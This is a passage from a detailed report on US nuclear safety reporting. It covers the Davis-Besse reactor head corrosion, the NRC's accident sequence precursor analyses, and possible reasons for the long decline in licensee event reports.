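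During the refuelling of April 2000, staff found a red-brown crust over an inch thick on much of the head, and needed crowbars to break it up. A video taken after the cleaning shows a thick layer still around the central nozzles. The plant's own procedure identified rust-coloured boric acid as a sign of corrosion.

| Sign | Whether the licensee had to report it | What the licensee did |
|---|---|---|
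| Boric acid on the head, 1996 and 1998 | No, unless staff traced it to a cracked nozzle | Wrote internal reports and removed what it could reach |
| Higher coolant leakage from unknown sources, from 1998 | No, because it stayed below the limit of 1 gallon a minute | Searched the containment and blamed the flanges |
| Clogged air coolers, 1998 to 2001 | Only if the coolers were inoperable | Cleaned them, and reported them voluntarily after the cavity came to light |
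| Clogged monitor filters, 1999 | Not for the clogging itself | Changed them more often and commissioned the laboratory test |
| Rust-coloured crust, April 2000 | Not for the crust, but corroded steel underneath would have been reportable | Removed part of it and recorded the problem internally |
| Cracked nozzles at other plants, 2001 | No, because the criteria cover only the licensee's own plant | Answered questions from the NRC |

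Until January 2001, the rules still required licensees to report any condition outside the design basis. The cavity was certainly such a condition, but the broader wording made no difference because nobody knew the cavity existed. The catch-all rule on significant safety information probably came closest to covering the laboratory result. But that rule applies only if the licensee recognises that the information is significant, and FENOC's staff had found a harmless explanation for each sign.

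The plant's leak detection systems would not have helped much either. The NRC team calculated that a crack leaking a thousandth of a gallon a minute would deposit about 15 pounds of boric acid in a year, but the systems could not detect so small a flow. The best way to find such a leak was to look at a clean head. Nuclear Engineering International's *Cracked nozzles lead to corrosion* reports that very small deposits of boric acid revealed the first cracked nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. At Davis-Besse, the old crust would have hidden the same evidence.

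### The bulletin and the negotiated date

In spring 2001, inspections at Oconee revealed cracks running around several nozzles, which could eventually have caused a nozzle to break off. The NRC responded with a bulletin asking licensees about their past inspections and future plans. It recommended that the most susceptible plants, including Davis-Besse, inspect their nozzles by 31 December. By the end of November, inspections had found cracks at every other reactor of the same make as Davis-Besse's.

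FENOC wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown in spring 2002. In its answers in autumn 2001, it acknowledged that boric acid had hidden four central nozzles since 1996, and argued that these nozzles fitted so tightly that a crack would leave no visible residue. The calculated overlap between nozzle and head was at most 25 millionths of an inch, less than a tenth of the manufacturing tolerance. The NRC team later called FENOC's conclusion unrealistic.

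The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of 2001. After FENOC supplied more information, the agency let the plant run until 16 February 2002, provided FENOC took extra precautions and then examined every nozzle. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), an advocacy group critical of nuclear power, later quoted an analysis in which the NRC conceded that the risk might exceed its normal guidelines but judged that it would not be "undue".

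The cavity probably grew little in the extra weeks, by about a quarter of an inch if the rate was 2 inches a year. The greater danger was that the reactor ran at full pressure for those weeks with only the liner in place.

### What FENOC reported

At 13:30 on 27 February, ultrasonic tests showed that one nozzle had cracked through. FENOC telephoned the NRC at 15:42 and cited the eight-hour criterion for a seriously degraded barrier. The technical specifications allowed no pressure boundary leakage, so the decision to report was straightforward. The NRC was not surprised, because it already considered the plant highly susceptible to such cracks.

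On 5 March FENOC called again to report that nozzles 1 and 2 were also leaking, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 6, 2002* (2002). FENOC said that all inspections were complete and that this "completes evaluation of the extent of the condition". Workers had started machining nozzle 3 the same day.

FENOC gave the NRC details of the cavity between 6 and 10 March and reported the damage to the head in LER 2002-002. On 12 March the NRC sent its inspection team and warned other plants, and by 18 March it had issued a new bulletin on reactor heads. A later warning, the NRC's *Information Notice 2002-13* (2002), listed signs that other licensees should look for, based on what the team had found at Davis-Besse.

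The wider review that followed exposed another serious fault, a sump in the containment floor that debris could have clogged. After a large leak, emergency pumps would draw spilled coolant from this sump and return it to the reactor. A torn liner would have caused such a leak. FENOC reported the fault in November 2002. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cited an NRC finding that it dated from the start of operation in 1977.

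The clogged air coolers raised a harder reporting question. They had corroded, mussel shells and other deposits had blocked some of their tubes, and someone had left a piece of plywood in a supply pipe. FENOC's engineers decided the coolers had been degraded but operable, so no criterion required a report. FENOC submitted one voluntarily, *LER 2002-008-01* (2003). The engineers' judgement about cooling capacity assumed the sump would be available, which the other LER had put in doubt. Both documents were public and the second referred to the first, so a reader could at least see the problem.

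### Why the NRC missed it

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded in September 2002 that the event was preventable. It blamed the NRC, the industry and the plant for failing to follow up on what they knew from other reactors, the plant for not giving safety problems enough attention, and the NRC for not putting together the information it had about the plant.

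In 1993 the industry considered whether leaking nozzles could cause serious corrosion, and decided that staff would notice the leaks first. The NRC agreed. The owners of plants like Davis-Besse assumed that a leak would remove about 1 cubic inch of steel a year. At that rate, a hole the size of the one at nozzle 3 would have taken about a century to form. The test report behind that figure included a warning that the loss could speed up as a hole deepened. Later tests suggested that corrosion could advance about 4 inches a year. Some NRC staff knew this, but most did not.

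The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two. Its diagnosis resembles the Kemeny Commission's after Three Mile Island.

The NRC's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, investigated the negotiated date. According to ENR, a construction trade magazine, he concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. The NRC chairman, Richard Meserve, called the report "seriously inaccurate and misleading". A second inquiry covered the refuelling of April 2000. The agency was more contrite this time and admitted an "institutional failure", as quoted in Bell (2004), *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*.

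Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), similarly found in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that the NRC's oversight had not produced accurate information about the plant. Inspectors knew of signs of leakage and corrosion but did not recognise their importance or fully report them. In 2000, the resident inspector saw a photograph of the rust and boric acid on the head. The auditors also found that the NRC's process for allowing the delay lacked credibility. The NRC (2004) complained that a draft of the report was unbalanced.

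The photograph is the strongest evidence against blaming the reporting rules alone. A written report in 2000 might have reached someone who understood what the crust meant, but it might also have repeated FENOC's explanation that the flanges were leaking.

### A duty that depends on discovery

FENOC called the NRC just over two hours after it had firm evidence of a leak. Before that, it had little to gain from looking harder, and the reporting criteria gave it no reason to. If staff had cleaned the whole head, they might have found a cracked nozzle, and a confirmed leak would have kept the reactor shut down until they repaired the leak. Leaving the crust in place created no duty to report. This does not prove that anyone avoided looking on purpose, since managers also wanted to limit workers' radiation doses and seem to have sincerely thought cracks unlikely.

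Cracks at Oconee prompted the NRC's bulletin, which led to the inspection that uncovered the damage at Davis-Besse. Sharing news of a fault at one plant therefore helped to uncover a much worse one at another. The bulletin also let the NRC ask about a barrier that nobody at Davis-Besse had reported as degraded, but the NRC's decision on the inspection date then depended on the accuracy of FENOC's answers.

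Those answers led to penalties. In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million. In January 2006 FENOC agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the plant running past the end of 2001. Juries later convicted two former employees of making false statements and acquitted a contractor.

In *Regulating the NRC*, an Ohio public radio report (Schaefer, 2002), an NRC official said the agency would have shut the plant down immediately if it had known about the hole. In February 2003 the NRC ordered licensees of pressurised-water reactors to inspect their reactor heads by specified methods and on a set schedule, whether or not they suspected a leak.

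## What analysts learned from the reports

In the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor program, analysts use licensees' reports to calculate how close harmless failures came to becoming accidents. They estimated that the faults found at Davis-Besse in 2002 carried about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage. A panel reviewing the first large study of reactor risk had recommended such work in 1978, and the NRC began it in summer 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident. In 1998, the commissioners approved moving the program to the agency's research office and wanted it to stay independent of the staff who license plants.

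### From a report to a probability

Contractors at Idaho National Laboratory read the LERs, apart from those about security, and compare them with criteria in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). The criteria cover reactor trips with complications, losses of offsite power, coolant leaks, and the loss of a train in certain safety systems. The contractors may also select any other event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. Most LERs are not selected for further analysis.

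An NRC analyst reviews the rest and can often dismiss a case with a simple calculation that uses pessimistic assumptions. Hunter describes a case at Watts Bar in Tennessee, where one train of a low-pressure cooling system was out for maintenance when an operator mistakenly closed a valve on the other. That left the plant with no working train, but the operator reopened the valve four minutes later, so the added risk was very small.

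An analyst studies each remaining case in detail, using the NRC's computer model of that plant. The model combines the events that could start an accident with the chance that each safety system would fail to respond. The analyst changes the model to match the report, for example by treating a seized pump as certain to fail, and estimates whether the operators could have repaired the equipment or used something else in time. A second analyst checks the work. Since 2024, the licensee has had 30 days to comment on every preliminary finding that its plant had a precursor. Before that, the NRC asked for comments only on the more serious ones.

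### Measuring events and conditions

For an event such as a loss of offsite power, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability (CCDP). This is the chance that the event would have led to core damage, given the equipment that had failed or was out of service.

In a simplified, invented example, a plant has lost offsite power and one of its two diesel generators is broken. The other generator has a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and if it does, the operators have a 1 in 20 chance of not restoring power in time. The conditional core damage probability (CCDP) is 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000. If both generators had been available and their failures were independent, it would have been 1 in 50,000.

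For a degraded condition without an event, analysts calculate the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP). The NRC writes this as ΔCDP = CCDP − CDP. In this case, the CCDP is the probability of core damage during the period when the fault existed, and the CDP is the probability for the same period without the fault. For small probabilities, the increase is roughly:

ΔCDP = (core damage frequency with the fault − normal core damage frequency) × duration

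Suppose a failed pump raises a plant's core damage frequency from 2×10⁻⁵ to 1×10⁻⁴ a year, and staff find it after 30 days. Over those 30 days, the failure adds 8×10⁻⁵ × 30/365, or about 6.6×10⁻⁶, to the probability of core damage, roughly 1 in 150,000.

A condition is a precursor if its ΔCDP is at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. The pump in the example would count, but not if staff had found the problem within about four and a half days. An event or condition is an "important" precursor at 10⁻⁴ and a "significant" precursor at 10⁻³.

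The threshold for events can be higher than one in a million, because it is at least as high as the plant's CCDP for a reactor trip in which the plant permanently loses its normal means of removing heat. This keeps ordinary trips out of the count but makes results harder to compare between plants. In March 2024, a transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana cut off part of the plant's outside power and tripped the reactor. The CCDP was 6×10⁻⁶, below Waterford's threshold of 1.8×10⁻⁵, so the fire was not a precursor. A loss of offsite power at South Texas that July had a lower CCDP, 4×10⁻⁶, but was a precursor.

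NRC inspectors also use risk models to rate a licensee's failings, from green (below 10⁻⁶) through white and yellow to red (10⁻⁴ or more). The precursor analysts adopt these ratings where they can. But the inspectors' process generally considers one problem at a time, and only if the licensee was at fault. Precursor analysts also have to consider problems that nobody could reasonably have prevented and problems that overlapped by chance. When a diesel generator failed at Sequoyah in Tennessee in 2023, the NRC decided that no performance deficiency had caused the failure. The precursor analysts still calculated risk increases of 1×10⁻⁵ and 5×10⁻⁶ for the plant's two reactors.

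Plants have backup safety equipment, but overlapping faults can disable both the equipment and its backup. Suppose one of a plant's two emergency diesel generators fails its monthly test, and engineers conclude that it would not have worked at any time since the previous test. If the other generator was out for maintenance for five of those days, the plant had no emergency power for five days, even though neither maintenance nor a single failure is unusual. To find these overlaps, analysts search up to a year of the plant's other LERs.

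### What they found

*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) presented the program's first results. Reviewers started with about 19,400 report abstracts from 1969 to 1979, chose 529 for a closer look, according to NRC meeting minutes, and identified 169 precursors.

Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, gives the counts up to 1997. The later figures in the table come from an NRC annual report and from Hunter.

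| Period | Precursors | Average per year | What analysts counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 169 | 15 | Events chosen by judgement, with no numerical threshold |
| 1980–1981 | 58 | 29 | The same |
| 1984–1986 | 145 | 48 | The same, including some with probabilities below 10⁻⁹ |
| 1988–1992 | 146 | 29 | Only those above 10⁻⁶ |
| 1993–1997 | 54 | 11 | Only those above 10⁻⁶ |
| Ten years ending in the late 2010s | 138 | 14 | Current thresholds, and more long-lasting faults in single components |
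| 2015–2024 | 74 | 7 | The same |

These figures do not form a consistent series because the NRC has repeatedly changed its models and screening criteria. Sattison considered it inappropriate to draw overall risk trends from the program's reports. The NRC does report a statistically significant fall since 1969, but cautions that judgements about safety should not rest on precursors alone. It thinks the early counts are probably too low, because reviewers usually ignored the failure of one train if another still worked. The simplified calculations used until 1992 may also have exaggerated the risk of some events.

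The number of the most serious cases has fallen so much that changes in method probably don't explain all of the drop. The NRC lists 57 significant precursors, excluding the Three Mile Island accident. Of these, 41 occurred before 1980, and the only one since 1996 was at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002. That plant accounts for seven of the 57.

Two events had by far the highest CCDPs. In March 1975, an engineer at Browns Ferry in Alabama set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks in a wall. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling, and the operators kept the core cool with pumps meant for other jobs. The NRC puts the CCDP at 0.4. In March 1978, an instrument power supply failed at Rancho Seco in California, which cut off the normal water supply to the steam generators. Faulty readings suggested that there was still enough water, so the operators were slow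 to turn on the backup supply and a steam generator boiled dry. The CCDP was 0.3.

Most of the 57 precursors were events. Only about ten were faults that staff found through tests or inspections, without any upset to the plant. In 2024, by contrast, eight of the ten precursors were degraded conditions, which lasted an estimated 92 days to a year. These hidden faults usually carry less risk than the worst events. Two losses of offsite power account for about 65% of the total risk from the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024.

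Problems with emergency diesel generators recur throughout the reports. About ten of the 57 significant precursors combined a loss of offsite power with a generator that failed or was unavailable. In 2024, generator problems accounted for six of the ten precursors, but one broken generator at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania counted twice because it served two reactors. Hunter counts 16 generator precursors in the latest three years, tying the program's record, but the ten-year trend is not statistically significant.

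Hunter also examined why equipment had failed in cases that involved inspection findings. The most common causes were inadequate procedures and ineffective corrective action programs. The procedure that left the valves open at Palisades in 1979 would fit this pattern well.

### Failure rates and warnings

LERs also help analysts estimate how often equipment fails. For the first precursor study, analysts divided the number of reported failures by an estimate of how often the equipment had been needed or tested. They had to estimate this because plants do not report to the NRC each time a pump starts normally. The Idaho laboratory still reads LERs for NRC studies of how often accident-starting events occur and how well safety systems work.

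Reports can also prompt warnings to other plants. *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives* (Travers, 1999) lists sorting precursors by their implications for other plants as one of the program's secondary objectives. But some of the most useful warnings, such as those about sticking control rods in 1985 and cracked reactor head nozzles in 2001, came from engineers recognising a physical process that could be at work elsewhere, and did not depend on a calculated probability.

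Two events on the list of significant precursors form an early pattern that deserved such a warning. In April 1974, clogged strainers reduced the flow to backup feedwater pumps at Point Beach in Wisconsin. In November 1975, strainers on the same kind of pumps clogged at Kewaunee, another Wisconsin plant. The NRC later calculated a core damage probability of 3 in 100 for each event.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Operating Experience* (2025) found that the NRC used past experience effectively when inspecting diesel generators. But the agency's guidance needed updating, and some members of the technical group responsible for generators did not know their roles. One of the audit's seven recommendations was to systematically tell people that they belonged to the group. In July 2026, the NRC replied that it had updated the membership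 lists.

### Limits of the method

The first models covered only four kinds of starting event and treated plants of the same general type as nearly identical. Minarick and Kukielka estimated 2.3×10⁻³ core damage accidents per reactor-year for 1969 to 1979. At that rate, today's 95 reactors would have one about every five years. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 1.6×10⁻⁴, or about one every 66 years for those 95 reactors. Sattison attributes the drop to safer systems, but the first estimate also included the events at Three Mile Island, Rancho Seco and Browns Ferry.

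Reviewers questioned these absolute numbers. The NRC acknowledged that the questions were "substantive" and considered the program most reliable for identifying important accident sequences. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) assessed the study for Science Applications, which employed both of the study's authors, so the review was less independent than its title suggests.

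Analysts could not model every reported event. For 1990, they identified 28 precursors and set aside 53 other potentially significant events because these were impractical to analyse or the reports gave too little information. The models are now much better and cover earthquakes and high winds. But as of 2024 most still left out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts had to estimate those risks separately. The gap is serious because the worst precursor on the list was a fire.

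The program also measures only the risk of core damage. Under an older NRC flow chart, analysts reject events whose only effects would come after core damage. An open containment like the one at Palisades could let radioactivity escape in an accident without making the accident more likely, so its ΔCDP could be close to zero. A degraded barrier can therefore be important even if its score is low.

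A ranking by probability can also hide the most useful lesson. The Davis-Besse event of September 1977 has a CCDP of 1 in 1,000, and 29 events from before the Three Mile Island accident score higher. Someone working down the list could have spent months on other cases before reaching the one that was about to happen again. The B&W engineer who tried to warn the company had noticed how the operators misunderstood the plant, which is hard to express as a failure rate. Sattison similarly thought the urgency after Three Mile Island had led the program to focus too much on how close each event came to core damage and too little on ranking precursors by how often they occurred.

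Weak management is even harder to model. An analyst can enter a broken generator as failed, but has no obvious way to enter a corrective action program that keeps overlooking generator faults, so the program's weakness affects the result only after something breaks.

Analysts also need someone to find and report the fault. Sattison described compliance with the reporting rules as "virtually absolute", because resident inspectors would readily notice a missing report and the penalties are severe. That may be nearly true of faults that staff recognise, but not of hidden ones like the corrosion at Davis-Besse. The failure of a single train often doesn't require a licensee event report (LER), so analysts may miss an overlap with a fault elsewhere. They learn of some of these failures from inspection reports and conversations with NRC risk specialists. In October 2024, a diesel generator at Waterford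 failed during a 24-hour test. The licensee issued no LER, but analysts added the case to the precursor count through an inspection finding.

Analysts calculate what could have happened with the equipment and procedures that existed at the time, which limits the problem of hindsight. A licensee that wants credit for a backup system must show that operators already had instructions and training for using it. But what analysts add to a model still depends on what investigators now know. The Davis-Besse estimate, for example, includes the sump fault that the licensee reported months after the cavity.

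### Precursors and the case for fewer inspections

The NRC has accepted some of these criticisms. In 1992 its executive director agreed with the agency's reactor safety advisers that the precursor data might hold more useful information. He promised better estimates and more work on the causes of trends. The analyses for 1994 then used models specific to individual plants.

By 2026, in comments published by the NRC, a commissioner had cited the program's falling precursor counts since 2000, along with other measures, in support of cutting routine inspections. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) makes the same general case, attributing the cuts partly to better industry performance.

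The long-term improvement justifies reconsidering how inspectors spend their time. But Hunter found no significant trend in the overall precursor rate from 2015 to 2024, and about half the precursors in that decade came from inspection findings. With fewer inspection hours, the NRC may find fewer faults like the one at Waterford, and the lower count would look like better safety. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out on 16 June, two weeks before the new inspection procedures were due to start, so any resulting drop in the count would first appear in a later edition.

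## Why the number of reports fell

Licensees sent the NRC 165 licensee event reports (LERs) in 2024, about one-eighth of the roughly 1,400 a year they sent in the late 1990s. The NRC receives an LER only if a fault exists, someone finds it, and the licensee decides that the rules require a report. The drop may therefore mean that plants have fewer faults and are safer, but the count would also fall if licensees searched less or took a narrower view of what they must report.

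### The yearly totals

The NRC's precursor analysts have published a comparable count for each calendar year since 2016. Earlier figures are rougher. The 1970s figure in the table is an average based on the 19,400 report abstracts that the first precursor study started with. The two figures from around 2001 come from the NRC's *Agency information collection activities*, a paperwork estimate the agency sent to the White House budget office when it changed its rules. For fiscal year 2013, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* gives the number of candidates that the NRC screened for precursors, which should be close to the number of LERs.

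| Period | LERs per year | Per reactor | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | about 1,760 | – | Average, under the old plant-by-plant requirements |
| **January 1984** | | | **National rule on written reports takes effect** |
| Late 1990s | about 1,400 | 13 | NRC estimate |
| **January 2001** | | | **Amended criteria take effect** |
| From 2001 | 1,130 | 11 | NRC forecast |
| Fiscal 2013 | about 458 | 4.6 | Candidates screened for precursors |
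| 2016 | 368 | 3.7 | Count |
| 2017 | 307 | 3.1 | Count |
| 2018 | 252 | 2.5 | Count |
| 2019 | 199 | 2.1 | Count |
| 2020 | 137 | 1.4 | Count |
| 2021 | 135 | 1.4 | Count |
| 2022 | 135 | 1.4 | Count |
| 2023 | 138 | 1.5 | Count |
| 2024 | 165 | 1.7 | Count |

The per-reactor figures assume 104 reactors around 2001, 100 from 2013 to 2018, and 95 since then. The fleet was much smaller for most of the 1970s, so there were far more reports per reactor than in the 1990s.

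Even the recent counts depend on the method. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2020 Annual Report* (2021) counts only the latest revision of each LER and leaves out cancelled reports, security reports and those linked to telephone notifications. It gives 199 for 2019, while the previous edition, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2019 Annual Report* (2020), gave 218. The difference is small compared with the overall fall.

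The table cannot show how much the 1984 rule changed the count. The rule removed many reports of minor single failures but required a report for every unplanned reactor trip, so its effects partly cancelled out.

### Narrower criteria and fewer reactors

If narrower criteria caused the fall, the count should have dropped when the new rule took effect and then levelled off. The NRC expected the 2001 amendments to remove about 270 LERs a year, or 19%. Many of these were trivial. Callan had complained in 1998 that some LERs concerned only a late test of equipment that turned out to work. NRC staff expected the remaining reports to have a "more direct safety nexus".

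The amendments may have removed more reports than the NRC expected, and its estimate of 1,400 may have been too high. But the count fell by another 63% between 2016 and 2020, although the NRC did not rewrite the criteria for written reports in that period.

Plant closures explain little of the fall. The number of reactors fell from 104 around 2001 to 93 in 2022, according to GlobalSpec's *Annual performance rankings released for US nuclear power plants*. Between 2016 and 2020, the fleet shrank by roughly five reactors. Even if each of those had filed three times the average number of LERs, their closure would account for about 55 of the 231-report drop.

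### Fewer trips and dangerous events

Reluctance to report cannot alone explain the fall, because reactor trips became much rarer and a trip is hard to hide. The plant stops supplying electricity, and the licensee must telephone the NRC within four hours. The total number of LERs in 2024, for all causes, is only a quarter of the 660 a year that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had expected from trips alone under the 1983 rule. INPO based that estimate on a single month, but an unusual month could hardly explain so large a gap.

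Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Event Rates* (2023) tracks trips and other events that can lead to accidents, using data from 1988 to 2022. The data come from LERs, so the series is only a partly independent check on reporting, though it is more trustworthy for trips than for hidden faults.

Other measures also improved. According to the NRC, plants have needed their safety systems far less often since 1985. In fiscal 2007 it counted about 25 activations across roughly 104 reactors. Wright (2015), in *5th Annual UCS Report on the NRC and Nuclear Power Safety*, found that incidents serious enough for the NRC to send a special inspection team fell from 15 in 2009 to 9 in 2014. Wright wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the NRC and had little reason to exaggerate the improvement.

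The most dangerous events have also become much rarer. In the decade before 1998, an average of five precursors a year had at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage, with as many as 13 in one year (NRC 1998). Hunter lists two in total from 2015 to 2024. Even allowing for changes in the analysts' models, a real improvement seems very likely.

These measures explain much of the long decline but less of the fall after 2016. By 2007, safety systems started so rarely that eliminating every start would have removed only about 25 reports a year. The average number of significant reactor events has been close to zero for more than 25 years, according to the NRC, so it could barely have fallen further.

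### Equipment and maintenance after 2016

In its precursor screening, the NRC selected 62 LERs for closer study in 2016 and 29 in 2020, a drop of 53%. Reports that looked important declined almost as fast as the rest. If licensees had only stopped reporting trivial problems, the number selected would have stayed about the same. Either plants had fewer important failures, or licensees stopped reporting some of those too.

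Better maintenance would be the most encouraging explanation. To confirm it, researchers would need to know how often equipment fails when plants test or use it. LERs are poor evidence of this because they leave out successful starts and many single-train failures. INPO's data would be a better test, since it collects equipment failure reports from plants and provides them to the NRC's contractors.

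Emergency diesel generators are a useful case because plants test them regularly and their failures are often serious enough to count as precursors. The NRC found no significant trend in precursors involving failed generators from 2010 to 2019. There were none in 2019, for the first time in 20 years, but they soon returned to the record level that Hunter reports. Maintenance may have improved elsewhere in the plant, but the precursor record does not show an improvement for these generators.

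Some faults also last so long that the year of the report is a poor guide to when the plant became less safe. Of the 70 degraded conditions classified as precursors between 2011 and 2020, 16 had existed for at least a decade and seven dated from the plant's construction. A company that checks old calculations carefully will find more of these faults and look worse in the statistics.

Searches for design errors probably raised the number of reports in the 1990s. *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach*, a paper from Congress's auditors, notes that the NRC had questioned for more than ten years whether companies had accurate design information for their plants. Such a search produces reports even if no equipment has deteriorated. When it ends, the number of reports should fall, whether or not the engineers have found every error.

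### Changes in judgement

Licensees may also have narrowed what they consider reportable. The clearest test would be to give engineers descriptions of old events and ask whether they would report them under today's guidance. A sudden drop in reports after the NRC issued new guidance would also be evidence.

The recent decline was gradual. The NRC narrowed its guidance on lost safety functions in January 2013, and the count was still falling seven years later. This could be because companies slowly rewrote their procedures, or learned from each other which arguments the NRC accepted. The agency's 2024 supplement on degraded and unanalyzed conditions came too late to explain the fall, and the count rose by 20% that year.

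Further engineering analysis can also lead a licensee to retract a report. In November 2023, staff at the Dresden plant in Illinois found an air pocket in the pipes of a high-pressure emergency cooling system. They declared the system inoperable, vented the pipe and had it working again within 38 minutes. The licensee sent an LER in January 2024. Hunter records that the licensee retracted the report after a contractor calculated that the air would not have stopped the system from doing its job.

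The retraction was legitimate if the calculation was right. But analysts now leave retracted LERs out of their yearly totals, so a company that commissions more such calculations can lower the count without repairing anything. If it finishes the calculation before the reporting deadline, it may never file an LER.

### Serious faults without an LER

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program 2021 Annual Report* (2022) says that analysts were considering other sources of data because they were receiving fewer LERs about failures that licensees had reported in the past. The people who relied most on LERs were therefore worried about missing information. This does not show that anyone was breaking the rules, since the failures themselves may have become rarer.

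In May 2021, a faulty switch disabled one of the emergency diesel generators at the Davis-Besse plant. Analysts estimated that the generator had been unavailable for 99 days and that this had added about 1 in 110,000 to the chance of core damage. The licensee did not submit a licensee event report (LER). The NRC knew about the failure and sent a special inspection team, which found no performance deficiency behind the failure.

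Licensees again submitted 135 LERs in 2022, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2022 Annual Report* (2023). The next edition, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2023 Annual Report* (2024), lists five precursors, four of which had no LER. Those four came from three broken diesel generators, one each at the Summer, Calvert Cliffs and Sequoyah plants. The Sequoyah generator counted twice because it affected two reactors. The analysts learned of all four precursors through inspection findings.

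Across the annual reports for 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2024, six of 26 precursors had no LER. The true number of faults this serious without an LER could be higher, because analysts would probably never hear of a fault that produced neither an LER nor an inspection finding.

Some of the six missing LERs may not be violations. A plant usually has to send an LER for a single failed train only if the train stayed broken longer than the technical specifications allow. Analysts estimated that the three generator failures in the 2023 list lasted 162, 216 and 246 days, far longer than plants may normally run with a broken generator. But they made these estimates for a risk calculation, often after months of investigation, so the licensee may not have had firm evidence of such a long failure when it decided not to send an LER. The NRC could settle the question by publishing its view on whether each case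 required an LER.

There is also some evidence that licensees were not hiding more faults. If they were, inspectors should be finding a larger share of the precursors, but the ten-year share from inspection findings fell from 69% in 2016 to 51% in 2023, according to the NRC. This evidence is weak because inspectors often start from a problem the licensee has already disclosed, and they may have been finding fewer problems themselves.

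Enforcement records add little about missing reports. Millstone's late report on its faulty hatch in 2024 shows that a licensee can wrongly decide a condition is not reportable, but the licensee corrected that mistake itself. *Nation's Nuclear Power Plants Average a Fine a Week in Safety Penalties* (1991), an Associated Press review published in the Los Angeles Times, covered fines for all kinds of safety violations. Industry and NRC officials said plants had improved over the previous decade, yet the number of violations that led to fines had stayed fairly constant from year to year. Inspectors and employees had exposed many of these violations.

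### Violations committed and violations detected

Economists have a method for this problem, called detection-controlled estimation. Suppose a plant commits an average of λ violations between inspections, and an inspector finds each one with probability p. The average number of recorded violations is then:

recorded violations = λ × p

A record of three violations could mean that the plant committed three and the inspector found them all, or that it committed 30 and the inspector found a tenth of them.

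In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Feinstein (1989) applied the method to more than 1,000 NRC inspections. He modelled how often plants broke the rules, then extended the model to allow for violations that inspectors missed and violations that lasted from one inspection to the next. He used it to study what made plants more likely to break the rules, to rank the plants, and to examine how detection rates varied.

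Two simplified examples show where the extra information comes from. Suppose two inspectors visit similar plants, and neither is sent to worse ones than the other. If one finds six violations on average and the other finds three, the second probably detects violations at half the rate of the first. This shows their relative skill, but both could still be missing most violations.

Violations that persist until they are corrected can help estimate what share of violations inspectors find. Suppose a plant has ten violations, an inspector finds six, and the company corrects those six. A second inspection soon afterwards, at the same detection rate, would find 60% of the remaining four, or 2.4 on average. The second result is 40% of the first, which implies that each inspection misses about 40% of the violations present. The calculation fails if the plant commits new violations in the meantime,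 or if some violations are so well hidden that no inspector would find them, as the cavity at Davis-Besse was for years.

Policy can also change detection rates. The advocacy group POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) cites a 1993 Inspector General report in which NRC inspectors said they had been discouraged from finding violations. Public Citizen's *Regulations Violated at Nuclear Reactors Across Country* (1999) criticised an NRC "amnesty" under which the agency would penalise only the most serious violations until 30 March 2001. Lighter penalties may have made companies more willing to disclose problems. The policy was due to end about two months after the new reporting criteria took effect, so either change could have caused a drop in LERs in 2001.

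Feinstein studied violations that inspectors recorded, and most of the fall in LERs came after his study. But researchers could use the same approach on LERs, for example by comparing the number of reports a plant files before and after a new resident inspector arrives. If reports rise sharply while the equipment and operating conditions stay the same, the licensee was probably missing some reportable events before, or choosing not to report them.

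### How much safety a low count shows

Reports of events such as reactor trips and losses of outside power have fallen since the early 1980s mostly because plants became safer. These events are hard to hide, and the dangerous ones have become rare. The number of hidden faults reported is much weaker evidence of safety, because it also depends on how hard staff look and how they interpret what they find. The fall between 2016 and 2020 is the hardest to interpret. Plants probably had fewer important failures in those years, but nobody has shown either that equipment became reliable enough to explain a drop of almost two-thirds or that licensees broke the rules on a large scale.

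The NRC has sometimes treated the low count as good news in itself. In its annual report for 2020, it mentioned the record low number of LERs directly after concluding that its oversight remained effective. A better measure is the total risk from all the precursors in a year, which the agency also calculates. That total showed no significant trend from 2014 to 2023, but a few large events dominate it, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

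The two most dangerous events of the last decade happened in 2020 and 2021, when the count was at or near its lowest. In August 2020, a windstorm cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, creating a 1 in 1,250 chance of core damage. A year later, Hurricane Ida cut off outside power to the Waterford plant in Louisiana, where the chance was 1 in 2,000.

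## What watchdog groups found in the public record

The public can read the licensee event reports (LERs) behind these falling totals, along with many of the NRC's own inspection reports. Two advocacy groups have used these records to count what they called "near misses" at American reactors, a term the NRC and the industry disputed. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) counted special inspections by the NRC, and Greenpeace counted precursors.

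### What outsiders can read

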